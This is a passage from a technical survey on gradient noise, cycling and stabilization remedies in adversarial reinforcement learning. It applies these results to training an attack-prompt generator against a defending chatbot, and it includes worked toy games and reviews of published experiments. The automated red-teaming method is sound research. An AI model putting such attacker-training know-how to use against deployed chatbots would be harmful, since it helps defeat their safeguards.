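The group mean is now the standard baseline for language models, and dividing by the group's standard deviation is optional. *What Broke & Why* recommends starting with plain GRPO and changing it only when a specific problem appears. The main alternative baseline is PPO's critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* finds that PPO's lead over GRPO fades as batches grow, as expected if the critic helps mainly by reducing noise.

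### Baselines that depend on the action

Some generators choose several numbers independently, such as the components of a push on a robot, and receive one reward for all of them. Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, gave each component its own baseline, which may depend on all the other components. The gradient stays unbiased because the components are chosen independently. In the linear Gaussian example, an ideal baseline of this kind subtracts everything the other components contributed to the reward and cuts the variance from $(d+1)\|w\|^2$ to $2\|w\|^2$, about a thousandfold reduction in 2,000 dimensions.

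The measured gain was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained a policy to output a vector close to a fixed target, with the negative squared distance as the reward. In 12 dimensions, their baseline made no difference. In 2,000 dimensions, it cut the average number of iterations needed to solve the task from 671.5 to 595.5, or 11.3 percent, over five seeds. We can't tell from iteration counts alone whether the learned baseline achieved little of the possible noise reduction or whether something other than noise limited the speed of learning. The method doesn't carry over directly to text, where each token depends on the ones before it.

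Tucker and colleagues challenged the wider claim that action-dependent baselines speed up learning by lowering variance. They tested a simulated humanoid, using a standard method that blends sampled rewards with predicted ones. An ideal action-dependent baseline would have reduced the variance, but a learned one gave about the same variance as a learned baseline that depended only on the state. Errors in the learned baselines added far more variance than ignoring the action did.

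They then examined the published code of three earlier methods and found other explanations for the reported gains:

- **Q-Prop** rescaled one part of its gradient estimate but not the correction that should have kept it unbiased. With both parts rescaled, it did no better than trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO.
- **Stein control variates** had cut variance by up to six orders of magnitude in some cases, but only because the network that predicted rewards was poorly trained. An ordinary state baseline achieved a comparable cut. The code also fitted the baseline to the same batch it was used on, which biases the gradient.
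- **LAX** had two serious errors in its code for continuous control. With these corrected, it did not improve on a state baseline.

Tucker and colleagues did not re-run the experiments of Wu and colleagues, whose code was unavailable when they submitted their paper, so their criticism applies to that method only by analogy. They would expect an action-dependent baseline to help on the target-matching task, because it has a single step and a fixed reward, and the sampled action therefore causes all the noise. The two papers are compatible, since the theoretical reduction is real even though a better state baseline helps more on common control tasks. Tucker and colleagues got a consistent improvement just by making the predicted reward depend on the time left in the episode.

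### Noise from objectives, replies and the judge

An ordinary baseline cannot remove noise caused by the opponent's behaviour, but one that includes the opponent's action sometimes can. In a task with two communicating agents, Wu and colleagues let each agent's baseline use the other's state and action, and both learned considerably faster. An adversary that pushes a robot could likewise include the robot's action in its baseline, because the robot chooses its action at the same moment. A chatbot's reply, however, depends on the attack, so a baseline that used the reply would remove part of the signal along with the noise.

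Repeated replies are another option. If the generator writes $N$ attacks for one objective and the opponent answers each $m$ times, the variance is

$$\frac{\text{attack}}{N}+\frac{\text{reply}+\text{judge}}{Nm},$$

provided the judge's errors are independent. For a fixed total of $Nm$ replies, $m=1$ is always best, because new attacks reduce all three terms. Repetition pays only when an attack costs much more to produce than a reply.

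Larger batches reduce every kind of noise, but halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. They also don't automatically speed up learning. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, with eight answers to each. For an equal number of answers, the learning curves were about the same when the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size, but the larger batch learned more slowly when the learning rate stayed fixed. Over that range, large batches help by permitting larger steps.

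### Finer rewards and biased estimates

With a reward for each token, the algorithm can credit a token only with the rewards that follow it. If a text has $T$ tokens with independent, equally noisy rewards, the number of rewards that multiply a token's score falls from $T$ to about $T/2$ on average. Discounting reduces the noise further by multiplying a reward $k$ tokens ahead by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, but it also gives less weight to a token's long-term effects. A text discriminator can easily provide these rewards because it can rate partial sentences. A chatbot under attack usually replies only to the finished prompt, so a critic has to estimate how promising a partial attack is.

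Other methods accept some bias in exchange for much less noise. Gumbel-Softmax replaces each sampled word with a random weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The mixture changes smoothly with the generator's parameters, so a derivative can pass through the discriminator and back to the generator. But the discriminator then rates mixtures instead of words, and Tirotta and Lodi (2021) argue in *OptAGAN* that the discriminator can't judge word choice effectively. The method also needs derivatives through the opponent and the judge, which many attack settings rule out.

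*ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray et al., 2020) reduced noise by changing which texts the generator samples. The method samples mostly probable words and corrects for this by weighting each text by its normal probability divided by its probability under the modified sampling. It also caps large weights and adds a term that keeps the estimate unbiased. With these changes, a reward of only 0 or 1 per text was enough to train a pretrained generator further. However, the generator rarely tries unusual outputs, which an attack generator may need.

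### Why clipping and small steps only limit the damage

PPO's clipping does not change the noise in the gradient estimate. At the first gradient step on a new batch, every probability ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect. On later steps, it limits how much the generator changes in response to that batch, including to any errors in the judge's scores.

Small steps average the errors of successive batches, though each gradient estimate is as noisy as before. If training takes $k$ times as many steps, each $k$ times smaller, the generator moves equally far along the true gradient, but the variance of the accumulated noise falls by a factor of $k$. This works only while the gradient stays roughly the same. If the opponent is also learning, the rewards in older batches were measured against an opponent that has since changed.

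*Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) uses the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio to set the learning rate. On a 4-billion-parameter model, this rule and a variance-minimizing baseline each improved results, and combining them worked best.

### ScratchGAN

*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) provides the most informative older test of these remedies, a text generator called ScratchGAN. Earlier adversarial text generators, including SeqGAN, first learned from real text by maximum likelihood, which means raising the probability of each real next word. Adversarial training then changed them only a little. ScratchGAN skips the first stage. Its generator starts from random weights, apart from a fixed set of pretrained word vectors, and learns only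 through REINFORCE against a discriminator, so noisy gradients could easily have made training fail.

The discriminator reads a sentence word by word and gives each word the reward $2D-1$, where $D$ is its estimated probability that the text so far is real. The generator maximizes the discounted sum of future rewards, minus a moving average as the baseline. Batches contained 512 sentences for a news dataset and 768 for WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. The best discount factor for news was 0.23, so a reward two words ahead counted about 5 percent as much as an immediate one, but other values between 0 and 1 also gave good results.

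The main measure used to evaluate ScratchGAN was the Fréchet embedding distance. It represents real and generated sentences as vectors, fits a normal distribution to each set, and measures the distance between them. Lower is better. ScratchGAN scored 0.015 on news, against 0.084 for an earlier design with per-word rewards and no pretraining.

In the ablation, larger batches brought the biggest improvement. Regularizing the discriminator so that it could not memorize the training data came next, also with substantial gains. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues added the features one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order. They say larger batches both reduce gradient noise and make the competition between the two networks more stable, but the ablation doesn't separate these effects.

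Training was very stable. Across 50 seeds, the distance was 0.018 ± 0.0008, and no run diverged or suffered mode collapse. Across a wide range of other settings, the distance was 0.021 ± 0.0056. These figures are from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are weaker evidence of how the runs ended.

Several popular remedies did not help. Ensembles of generators and discriminators did no better than a single pair, and training against past versions of the opponent did no better either. Updating the discriminator five times per generator update also failed, as did a curriculum that started with a simple discriminator and later switched to a more complex one.

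ScratchGAN also had worse perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, than a model trained by maximum likelihood. Its perplexity on news was 154, against 42 for the maximum-likelihood model and 5,725 for a random one. The comparison favours maximum likelihood, which minimizes perplexity directly. But perplexity also rises sharply when a model gives real sentences very little probability, and a separate test suggested that the maximum-likelihood samples were more varied. ScratchGAN may therefore have lost some variety in its output, although none of the 50 runs collapsed outright.

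Tirotta and Lodi later compared these methods on three datasets, using a similar distance with a different sentence encoder:

| Dataset | Maximum likelihood | SeqGAN | ScratchGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 270,000 sentences | 0.926 | 1.934 | 0.466 |
| SNLI, 100,000 sentences | 0.376 | 0.919 | 0.539 |
| COCO captions, 10,000 sentences | 0.588 | 0.756 | 1.001 |

ScratchGAN performed best on the largest dataset and worst on the smallest. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had seen a related problem on another small dataset, where the discriminator quickly overfitted. A larger batch of generated text doesn't fix this overfitting, because there is still too little real text.

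### What noise explains

Gradient noise is a good explanation for failures that disappear when only the variance changes, such as the sudden collapses that Li and colleagues prevented and the tool-using model's failure without a baseline. It also explains much of the variation between random seeds and why large batches help.

Beyond some point, however, reducing noise further brings little benefit. Kaledin, Golubev and Belomestny (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Policy-Gradient Methods via Empirical Variance Minimization*, trained baselines to minimize the measured gradient variance directly. This cut the variance by a factor of up to about 1,000, yet performance in some environments barely changed. Tucker and colleagues' biased version of Q-Prop also beat the corrected one on two control tasks, so an unbiased gradient does not always give better results.

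Noise also doesn't explain why ScratchGAN failed with five discriminator updates per generator update, since the extra updates leave the generator's batch as large as before. It doesn't explain cycling either, since cycling occurs even when both players compute exact best responses. An exact gradient wouldn't necessarily keep a generator's attacks varied, because the expected reward contains no term for variety. If a failed run fails in the same way when repeated with several times as many samples per update and the same step size, noise is probably not the main cause.

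## Why two learners cycle, and how averaging, step sizes and opponent pools help

Two learners also cycle when they take small, exact gradient steps instead of switching to best responses. A game in which each player controls a single number is enough to show both this cycling and the effect of each of the usual remedies.

### The game xy

One player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. With step size $\eta$, simultaneous gradient steps are

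$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\eta x_k.$$

When we square both and add them, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{k+1}^2+y_{k+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_k^2+y_k^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. After 100 steps at $\eta=0.1$, the players have circled the equilibrium about 1.6 times and are 1.64 times as far from it as when they started. Each player moves in the correct direction against its current opponent, but their joint step is perpendicular to the line to the equilibrium.

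Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it. At $\eta=0.01$, the players need 1,000 steps to rotate through about the same angle, and the distance still grows by 5 percent. If the players instead take turns, with the second reacting to the first's new value, the quantity $x^2-\eta xy+y^2$ stays exactly constant, and they travel around an ellipse forever. Taking several steps per turn is equivalent to taking one larger step, because the opponent's number doesn't change during the turn. Once that larger step exceeds 2, which at $\eta=0.1$ means more than 20 steps per turn, the players move outward again.

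Sampling noise makes this worse. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward usually curves around a good policy, so later gradients undo a bad step, but the game $xy$ has no such curvature. If the two gradient estimates have a total variance of $\sigma^2$, each step changes the expected squared distance from $D^2$ to $(1+\eta^2)D^2+\eta^2\sigma^2$. Larger batches shrink only the second term.

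### Matching pennies between an attacker and a defender

The same dynamics appear in a simple contest between an attacker and a defender. Suppose the attacker has two attacks, A and B, the defender can guard against only one of them at a time, and an attack succeeds when the defender guards against the other one. Game theorists call this game matching pennies. If the attacker uses A with probability $p$ and the defender guards against A with probability $q$, the success rate is

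$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q=\tfrac12-2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

Apart from a constant and a scale factor, this is the game $xy$ with $x = p-\tfrac12$ and $y = q-\tfrac12$. At the only equilibrium, both sides choose each option with equal probability, because a defender can exploit any attacker that favours one attack.

The attacker gains nothing by randomizing, however. If the defender guards against A 51 percent of the time, A succeeds 49 percent of the time and B 51 percent, so the best response is to use B every time. Against a perfectly balanced defender, always using B earns exactly as much as the even mixture. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2023) states the general rule that once the other players' policies are fixed, a player faces an ordinary decision problem, which always has a deterministic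 optimal policy. So a policy gradient pushes the attacker toward a single attack until the defender adapts and the gradient reverses direction.

Because of this cycling, a single checkpoint can misrepresent how varied an attacker is. Suppose $p$ and $q$ circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.4. The success rate then swings between 34 and 66 percent and averages 50 percent, its value at equilibrium. The share of attack A swings between 10 and 90 percent. At a single checkpoint, the attacker may therefore use one attack 90 percent of the time, although it uses both equally often over a full cycle. Measuring at several checkpoints can distinguish this temporary narrowness from lasting narrowness, which also occurs against a frozen opponent.

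The logistic parameterization, the usual way of representing probabilities, makes the narrow phases last longer. The gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the attacker uses A half the time and about 0.01 when it uses A 99 percent of the time, so the attacker changes very slowly near the extremes.

Other update rules also cycle. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, plot two rock-paper-scissors players that use multiplicative weights, a rule that raises each action's probability exponentially with its payoff. The players start close to the equilibrium but still circle it.

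### Averaging past strategies

A player that circles the equilibrium spends time on every side of it, so the average of its positions can be much closer than any single one. In the game $xy$, adding up the updates for $x$ gives the average of $y$ over $K$ steps exactly:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}y_k=\frac{x_0-x_K}{\eta K}.$$

Starting from $x=1$ and $y=0$ with $\eta=0.1$, the players are 1.64 from equilibrium after 100 steps, but their average position is only 0.26 away. Because the spiral grows without limit, the average also moves away from equilibrium, and it is 1.44 away after 1,000 steps. If the players' positions stay bounded, as they do when the players take turns, the error of the average after $K$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/K$.

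The general proof uses regret, which is how much better a player would have done in total with the best single strategy chosen in hindsight. Let $f(x,y)$ be the amount that the first player pays the second, and let $R_x$ and $R_y$ be their regrets after $K$ rounds. Adding the two definitions gives

$$\max_y\frac1K\sum_k f(x_k,y)-\min_x\frac1K\sum_k f(x,y_k)\le\frac{R_x+R_y}{K}.$$

If $f$ is convex in $x$, then its value $f(\bar x,y)$ at the average strategy $\bar x$ is at most the average of the $f(x_k,y)$. If $f$ is also concave in $y$, the same argument works for the second player, and the pair of averages approaches equilibrium as long as regret grows more slowly than $K$. For a game with a fixed payoff table, Cen and Chi give an error of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds of multiplicative weights.

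Without convexity, the proof fails in two places. The average strategy may do worse than the strategies that went into it, and gradient steps may not have low regret. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that convexity already fails in games where actions change the state, even when each policy is a table of probabilities.

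Averaging two versions of a generator can produce broken attacks. Suppose each attack has an opening and an ending, and one version always writes attack A while the other always writes attack B. If we average their probabilities separately for the opening and the ending, half of the outputs will combine the opening of one attack with the ending of the other. Picking one version at random for each whole output always gives a complete attack. This is a true average of the strategies, but it requires storing the old versions. Averaging the networks' parameters guarantees neither result, and Cen and Chi call averaging neural networks intractable.

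### Unequal step sizes

Another remedy is to let one player learn much faster than the other. This does not help in the unbounded game $xy$, because each step still multiplies the size of the oscillation by $\sqrt{1+\eta_x\eta_y}$. It works when the strategies are bounded, as probabilities are.

Suppose both numbers must stay between −1 and 1, and $y$ learns much faster. Then $y$ moves to whichever limit is worse for the first player, and $x$ moves slowly back toward zero. When $x$ crosses zero, $y$ swings to the opposite limit. During each swing, $\eta_y x^2+\eta_x y^2$ stays roughly constant, so $x$ remains within about $\sqrt{\eta_x/\eta_y}$ of zero. If $y$ learns 100 times as fast, $x$ stays within about 0.1 of its equilibrium value of zero, while $y$ keeps swinging between its limits.

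Daskalakis and colleagues proved a result of this kind for policy gradients. The players use REINFORCE in a zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions, and each sees only the state, its own actions and its rewards. The theorem allows noisy gradients but requires their variance to be bounded. Each player therefore mixes in a small share of uniformly random actions, which prevents any probability from becoming tiny and its score from becoming huge. The game must also have some chance of ending in every round.

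The slow player's average shortfall then falls to $\epsilon$ after a number of episodes polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game. The step sizes must be proportional to $\epsilon^{10.5}$ for the slow player and $\epsilon^{6}$ for the fast one. Ignoring constants, $\epsilon=0.1$ gives step sizes of about $3\times10^{-11}$ and $10^{-6}$. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimize these exponents, so the theorem supports using unequal step sizes but offers little help in choosing them.

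The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only a version chosen at random from the whole run. The fast player approximates a best response, which can be a pure strategy. If the attacker is the fast player, training can yield a strong defender and an attacker that uses one attack at a time. To get a near-equilibrium attacker, one can make the attacker the slow player, or run the procedure twice with the roles switched, as Daskalakis and colleagues suggest for covering both sides.

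SeqGAN's instability with an undertrained discriminator is consistent with this explanation. But a faster discriminator does not always help, since ScratchGAN failed when its discriminator was given extra updates.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods keep the two learning rates equal and change the gradient. Each player replaces its current gradient $g_k$ with $2g_k-g_{k-1}$, on the assumption that the gradient will change by the same amount again. In the game $xy$, this adds a small component toward the equilibrium to every step. At $\eta=0.1$, the distance from equilibrium shrinks to 0.61 times its initial value in 100 steps, while the plain method increases it to 1.64 times.

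For games with a payoff table, Cen and Chi report that optimistic multiplicative weights brings both players' latest strategies to equilibrium at a geometric rate, if the equilibrium is unique and the step size is at most 1/8. A version with ordinary gradient steps doesn't need the equilibrium to be unique. Both rates depend on unspecified constants of the game, so the theorems can't be used to calculate how long convergence takes. They also assume exact gradients. Optimistic gradient steps use $2g_k-g_{k-1}$ in place of the current gradient $g_k$, which multiplies the variance by five when the gradients are estimated from independent batches, although the next step cancels the extra error.

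Proofs are harder to find for games with changing states. Daskalakis and colleagues tested a related method, extragradient, in which each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient for the real step. The method converged in their small examples, even though the examples violated the condition that existing proofs rely on. They left a proof of convergence as an open problem.

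### Regularization and moving reference policies

A penalty can supply the curvature that the game $xy$ lacks. If we also penalize each player by $\tau/2$ times the square of its own number, a simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2$. With $\eta=\tau=0.1$, the distance again falls to 0.61 of its initial value in 100 steps. The players converge only if $\eta<2\tau/(1+\tau^2)$, so at $\eta=0.1$ a penalty of $\tau=0.04$ is too weak, and they still spiral outward.

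Penalizing only one player is also enough here if $\tau > \eta$. A KL penalty on the generator alone might therefore stabilize both models.

When players choose actions with probabilities, training usually adds an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, with weight $\tau$. The bonus replaces the Nash equilibrium with a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{expected payoff}/\tau)$. In matching pennies this is still the even mixture. In most games the bonus moves the solution, because it pulls the probabilities of all actions, including useless ones, toward equality. If the attacker in matching pennies also had 98 attacks that never work, it would use them about 25 percent of the time at the equilibrium for $\tau=0.1$. With 10,000 such attacks, the share would be 97 percent.

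*Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2022) combines the entropy bonus with optimistic updates. Both players learn at the same rate, and their latest policies converge to the quantal response equilibrium at a geometric rate. Weakening the bonus lets the method come within $\epsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium in a number of steps that grows about as $1/\epsilon$. For games with a payoff table, Cen and Chi report that without optimism the number of steps grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, because the step size then has to shrink along with $\tau$.

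The 2022 theorem assumes that each policy is a table and the players have full information about the game, so there is no sampling noise. In games with an indefinite horizon, the number of steps also grows with the number of states, and for a text generator every partial text is a state.

A rough calculation shows that text generation is far from these conditions. According to Ma and colleagues, setting $\tau=\epsilon/\log A$ in a one-shot game with $A$ actions ensures that an $\epsilon$-accurate solution of the regularized game is within $2\epsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium. If we treat every 300-token text over a vocabulary of 50,000 as one action, $\epsilon=0.1$ requires $\tau\approx3\times10^{-5}$. With a step size $\eta$ of 1/4, the error shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per update, so it would take about 130,000 exact updates to fall by a factor of $e$. A practical entropy bonus may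 still dampen cycles, but these theorems don't show that it brings a text generator close to equilibrium.

| Remedy | What converges | Gradients | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged multiplicative weights | Average of past strategies | Exact | One-shot games with a payoff table |
| Unequal step sizes (Daskalakis and colleagues) | Slow player, at a randomly chosen step | Sampled, with limited variance | Tables |
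| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Both latest strategies, if the equilibrium is unique | Exact | One-shot games with a payoff table |
| Optimism and entropy (Cen and colleagues) | Both latest policies, to a quantal response equilibrium | Exact | Tables |

Regularizing toward a reference policy can replace the entropy bonus, and the reference can be updated during training. *NashDreamer* (2026) compares two methods that use a reference policy. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) pulls the policy toward a fixed reference, or magnet, and limits the size of each update. Its convergence proofs cover only quantal response equilibria. Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) subtracts a KL penalty from the reward and periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. Each replacement defines a new regularized game, and the solutions to these games approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

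Yu, Liu and L. (2025), in *NashPG*, put a similar sequence of penalties directly into the policy gradient objective. They proved that their idealized procedure gets strictly closer to equilibrium each round, and applied a practical version to Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em. The KL penalty usually used to train language models resembles MMD's fixed magnet.

### Past opponents and populations

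A learner can also train against a pool of old opponents, which has the effect of averaging without having to average networks. In fictitious play, the oldest such method, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier opponents. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) explains that playing this average means picking one earlier policy at random at the start of each game and keeping it to the end. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages converge to equilibrium.

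Training against a pool of opponents slows the cycling. When the pool already holds $t$ opponents, adding one changes the mixture by at most $1/(t+1)$, so the learner's target moves less as the pool grows. Each new attacker can still be pure, meaning it uses only one option. In matching pennies, fictitious play can produce a long series of attackers that each use only A or only B. The even mixture exists only in the pool as a whole, so keeping just the last attacker loses the variety.

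The double oracle method chooses the weights by building a table of how every policy in one pool does against every policy in the other and finding an equilibrium of that table. It then adds to each pool a best response to the other pool's equilibrium mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, two pools that contain only rock first gain paper and then scissors, after which the equilibrium is one third each. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use reinforcement learning to approximate each best response.

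Both fictitious play and double oracle can need many rounds, and each round is a complete training run. Continuing to train one network against saved checkpoints of its opponent takes less compute, but it only loosely imitates fictitious play because a few gradient steps don't produce a best response. Training against past opponents made no difference for ScratchGAN.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar trained in a league that contained past versions of its agents and agents trained to exploit the others. Rudolph and colleagues list AlphaStar among the deep-learning variants of fictitious play. For robot control, *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) replaces the single adversary of Pinto and colleagues with several. A population has an advantage over one adversary that keeps adapting to the controller, because the controller can't beat every member by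 adapting to one. This advantage disappears if the members all learn the same disturbance.

### Plain policy gradients against game-specific methods

The cycling results suggest that ordinary policy gradient methods should do badly in competitive games, and for years researchers used them mainly as weak baselines. Rudolph and colleagues tested this belief on five games with hidden information: a form of liar's dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million distinguishable situations, but they are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, meaning how much a best response could gain.

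Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three seeds each, then re-ran the best five with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. PPO, its variant PPG and MMD performed best and about equally well. R-NaD and a neural version of fictitious play matched them in some cases but usually did worse. PSRO and ESCHER, a method based on minimizing regret, were mostly uncompetitive.

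All three leading methods used an entropy bonus, so the results do not show that policy gradients work without regularization. The bonus's default strength came from earlier work on MMD and is higher than usual for single-agent problems. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons may have made PPO look weak by using too little entropy. They also caution that four of the five games are similar, that the comparison used the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious play although many newer ones exist, and that longer training might have changed the ranking.

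A uniform entropy bonus works poorly when many strategies are useless, a weakness that matters more for text generators than for these board games. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested PPO on games with many such strategies. In one, the player has to steer through a grid to a square marked rock, paper or scissors, and forfeits if it doesn't arrive in time. Most sequences of moves lead to a forfeit, so a strong entropy bonus keeps the policy forfeiting. Once the bonus is weak enough for the policy to reach the squares, it is too weak to keep the policy from settling near a single choice.

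Maidment and colleagues replaced the uniform target with a moving average of the network's own parameters. As the policy stops forfeiting, the average does too, but it still pulls the policy toward recently used strategies. In the grid version of a biased rock-paper-scissors game, this method converged within 2 million steps, while PPO with a linearly declining entropy bonus learned nothing for about 7 million. The methods finished about level on the ordinary version of the game, which supports the explanation that useless strategies cause the difference. These results are averages over 24 seeds at each method's best settings.

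The averaged network was usually less exploitable than the latest one, despite the theoretical objection to averaging parameters. Recent versions of one network are probably similar enough that averaging their parameters produces a network that behaves roughly like a mixture of them. Averaging the parameters of two separately trained attackers would not do this.

Tuning can still change the ranking. *GARIP* (2026), which also uses a running average as its reference, reports results at default settings for two small poker games:

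| Method | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| Running-average reference | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| R-NaD | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| MMD | 0.54 | 0.55 |

These are exploitabilities, so lower is better. MMD does worst here, but it was among the best methods in Rudolph and colleagues' tuned comparison. *GARIP* (2026) also finds that R-NaD matches the new method on small payoff-table games after tuning. Fictitious play with exact best responses scored 0.043 on Kuhn poker, better than all three, but computing exact best responses is infeasible in larger problems.

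In a further test, *GARIP* found no clear benefit from the pool of past opponents. It froze each policy trained on the Coin Game and measured how much reward a newly trained PPO opponent could earn against it. Opponents earned −1.72 ± 2.22 against policies from plain self-play and −0.04 ± 2.84 against policies from fictitious self-play, which uses the pool. Lower opponent reward is better for the frozen policy, so plain self-play did better on average, but the difference is smaller than the spread over ten seeds.

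For a generator of attack prompts, these results favour a reference policy over a uniform entropy bonus. Nearly all token sequences are useless as attacks, much like the move sequences that end in a forfeit, so a pretrained language model is a better reference than random tokens. The evidence is indirect because the games, unlike attacks on a chatbot, have exact rewards and are strictly zero-sum. Nobody can compute exact exploitability for a chatbot and its attacker, but researchers can still apply the Coin Game test by freezing the defender, training a new attacker against it, and comparing the new attacker's success rate with the co-trained attacker's.

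### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

The longest-running dispute over whether an adversary makes training more or less stable is in robot control. Pinto and colleagues reported that an adversary helps. On four simulated tasks, controllers trained with one had a higher mean reward over 50 seeds than those trained alone, even in tests without disturbances. Results also varied much less between seeds on the hopper task. With an adversary, the best controller's reward rose from 5,093 to 5,444 on a running task and from 5,418 to 5,854 on a walking task, but the best scores barely changed on the hopper and a swimming task.

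Stability here means that more seeds produce a good controller. Pinto and colleagues did not test whether the two policies approached an equilibrium. Their adversaries also had an easier learning problem than text generators do, since each adversary output only two to six force components at each time step. Pinto and colleagues limited the strength of these forces and warn that very large ones make learning unstable.

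Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined the same alternating scheme on linear systems with quadratic costs, where they could compute exact gradients. In their simplest example the state is one number, and each player pushes in proportion to it, the controller with strength $K$ and the adversary with strength $L$. Each time step multiplies the state by

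$$m=2.7+0.45K+0.15L,$$

so the system is stable when $m$ lies between −1 and 1. With a starting state of 1, the controller's total cost in a stable system is

$$\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-m^2}.$$

The last term in the numerator charges the adversary for its effort. The controller pays this cost, and the adversary tries to increase it.

Training can fail from a start that looks safe. With $K=-4.6$ and no adversary, $m$ is 0.63 and the state decays to zero. But if the adversary raises $L$ to about 2.47, $m$ reaches 1. The numerator is still positive there, at about 9.5, so the cost grows without limit as $L$ approaches that value. Zhang, Hu and Başar found that the adversary's updates moved directly toward the unstable region, even with a step size of $10^{-10}$. At the equilibrium value, $K\approx-5.50$, the adversary would need $L\approx5.15$ to reach the same boundary, and the penalty on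 its effort would exceed its gain.

A better starting controller isn't enough if each player trains for too long on its turn. From $K=-6.6$, the adversary converges to a stable best response, $L\approx-2.56$. The controller then trains against this fixed adversary and also drives the system toward instability. As $K$ approaches −2.92, $m$ approaches 1 and the numerator becomes negative, so the controller's cost falls without limit. The objective subtracts the adversary's effort from the controller's cost, and that effort grows with the state, so the controller can lower its cost by letting the state grow.

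Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that a different schedule converges. The adversary trains to its best response for each controller step, and the initial controller must already withstand the worst adversary. The controller stays robust throughout training and converges to the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ steps. This is an extreme case of unequal learning speeds, in which the controller learns slowly. The proof assumes exact gradients and linear dynamics.

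Simultaneous steps of equal size also converged in most of their tests with such a starting controller. The same updates would spiral outward on the game $xy$, but here each player's objective counts its own effort against it, which adds curvature much as a penalty does.

These results are compatible with Pinto and colleagues' measurements, because the adversary's force in the linear model grows with the state and the cost can become infinite, while the simulated robots faced limited forces in episodes of limited length. The linear examples show that taking turns does not by itself keep training stable, since training fails there even without sampling noise. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, add that when a system is hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and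 that too strong an adversary can make the final controller less robust.

Training against strong adversaries can also hurt performance when there is no attack, even without cycling or runaway growth. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studied adversaries that slightly alter a simulated robot's observations. Training against the strongest such adversary lowered the reward in undisturbed tests by 32 percent on the hopper, 56 percent on a walker, 72 percent on a running task and 68 percent on a four-legged robot. The worst result under attack improved on all four tasks, for example from 79 to 1,001 on the hopper.

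They attribute the lost reward to poor policies where the gradient vanishes and training gets stuck. The strongest adversary creates many such policies. They instead adjust the adversary's strength during training, which consistently beat training against the strongest adversary. Pinto and colleagues had found higher rewards without disturbances, but their adversary applied forces to the robot rather than changing its observations, so the two studies test different things.

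## When one side stops receiving a learning signal

Training can also stall with exact gradients and no cycling, because one player becomes too strong for the other to learn from. A simple model shows why the weaker player then struggles to catch up. Give the attacker skill $a$ and the defender skill $d$, and let an attack succeed with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

A small change in either player's skill changes $p$, the probability that an attack succeeds, at the rate $p(1-p)$. This rate is 0.25 in an even contest and about 0.001 when one attack in a thousand succeeds, so both players nearly stop learning once one of them dominates.

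Suppose we freeze the defender and let the attacker take exact gradient steps with a step size of 0.1. The attacker needs about 65 steps to reach a 50 percent success rate if it starts at 20 percent, about 1,080 if it starts at 1 percent and about 10,100 if it starts at 0.1 percent.

With sampled rewards, recovery is harder still. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, 98 percent of groups of 16 attacks contain only failures and so carry no signal under GRPO. GRPO gives extra weight to a lone success, but this raises the expected update only by a factor of about 3.9. The KL penalty keeps its full strength, so it dominates the updates of an attacker that almost never succeeds and pulls the attacker back toward the reference model.

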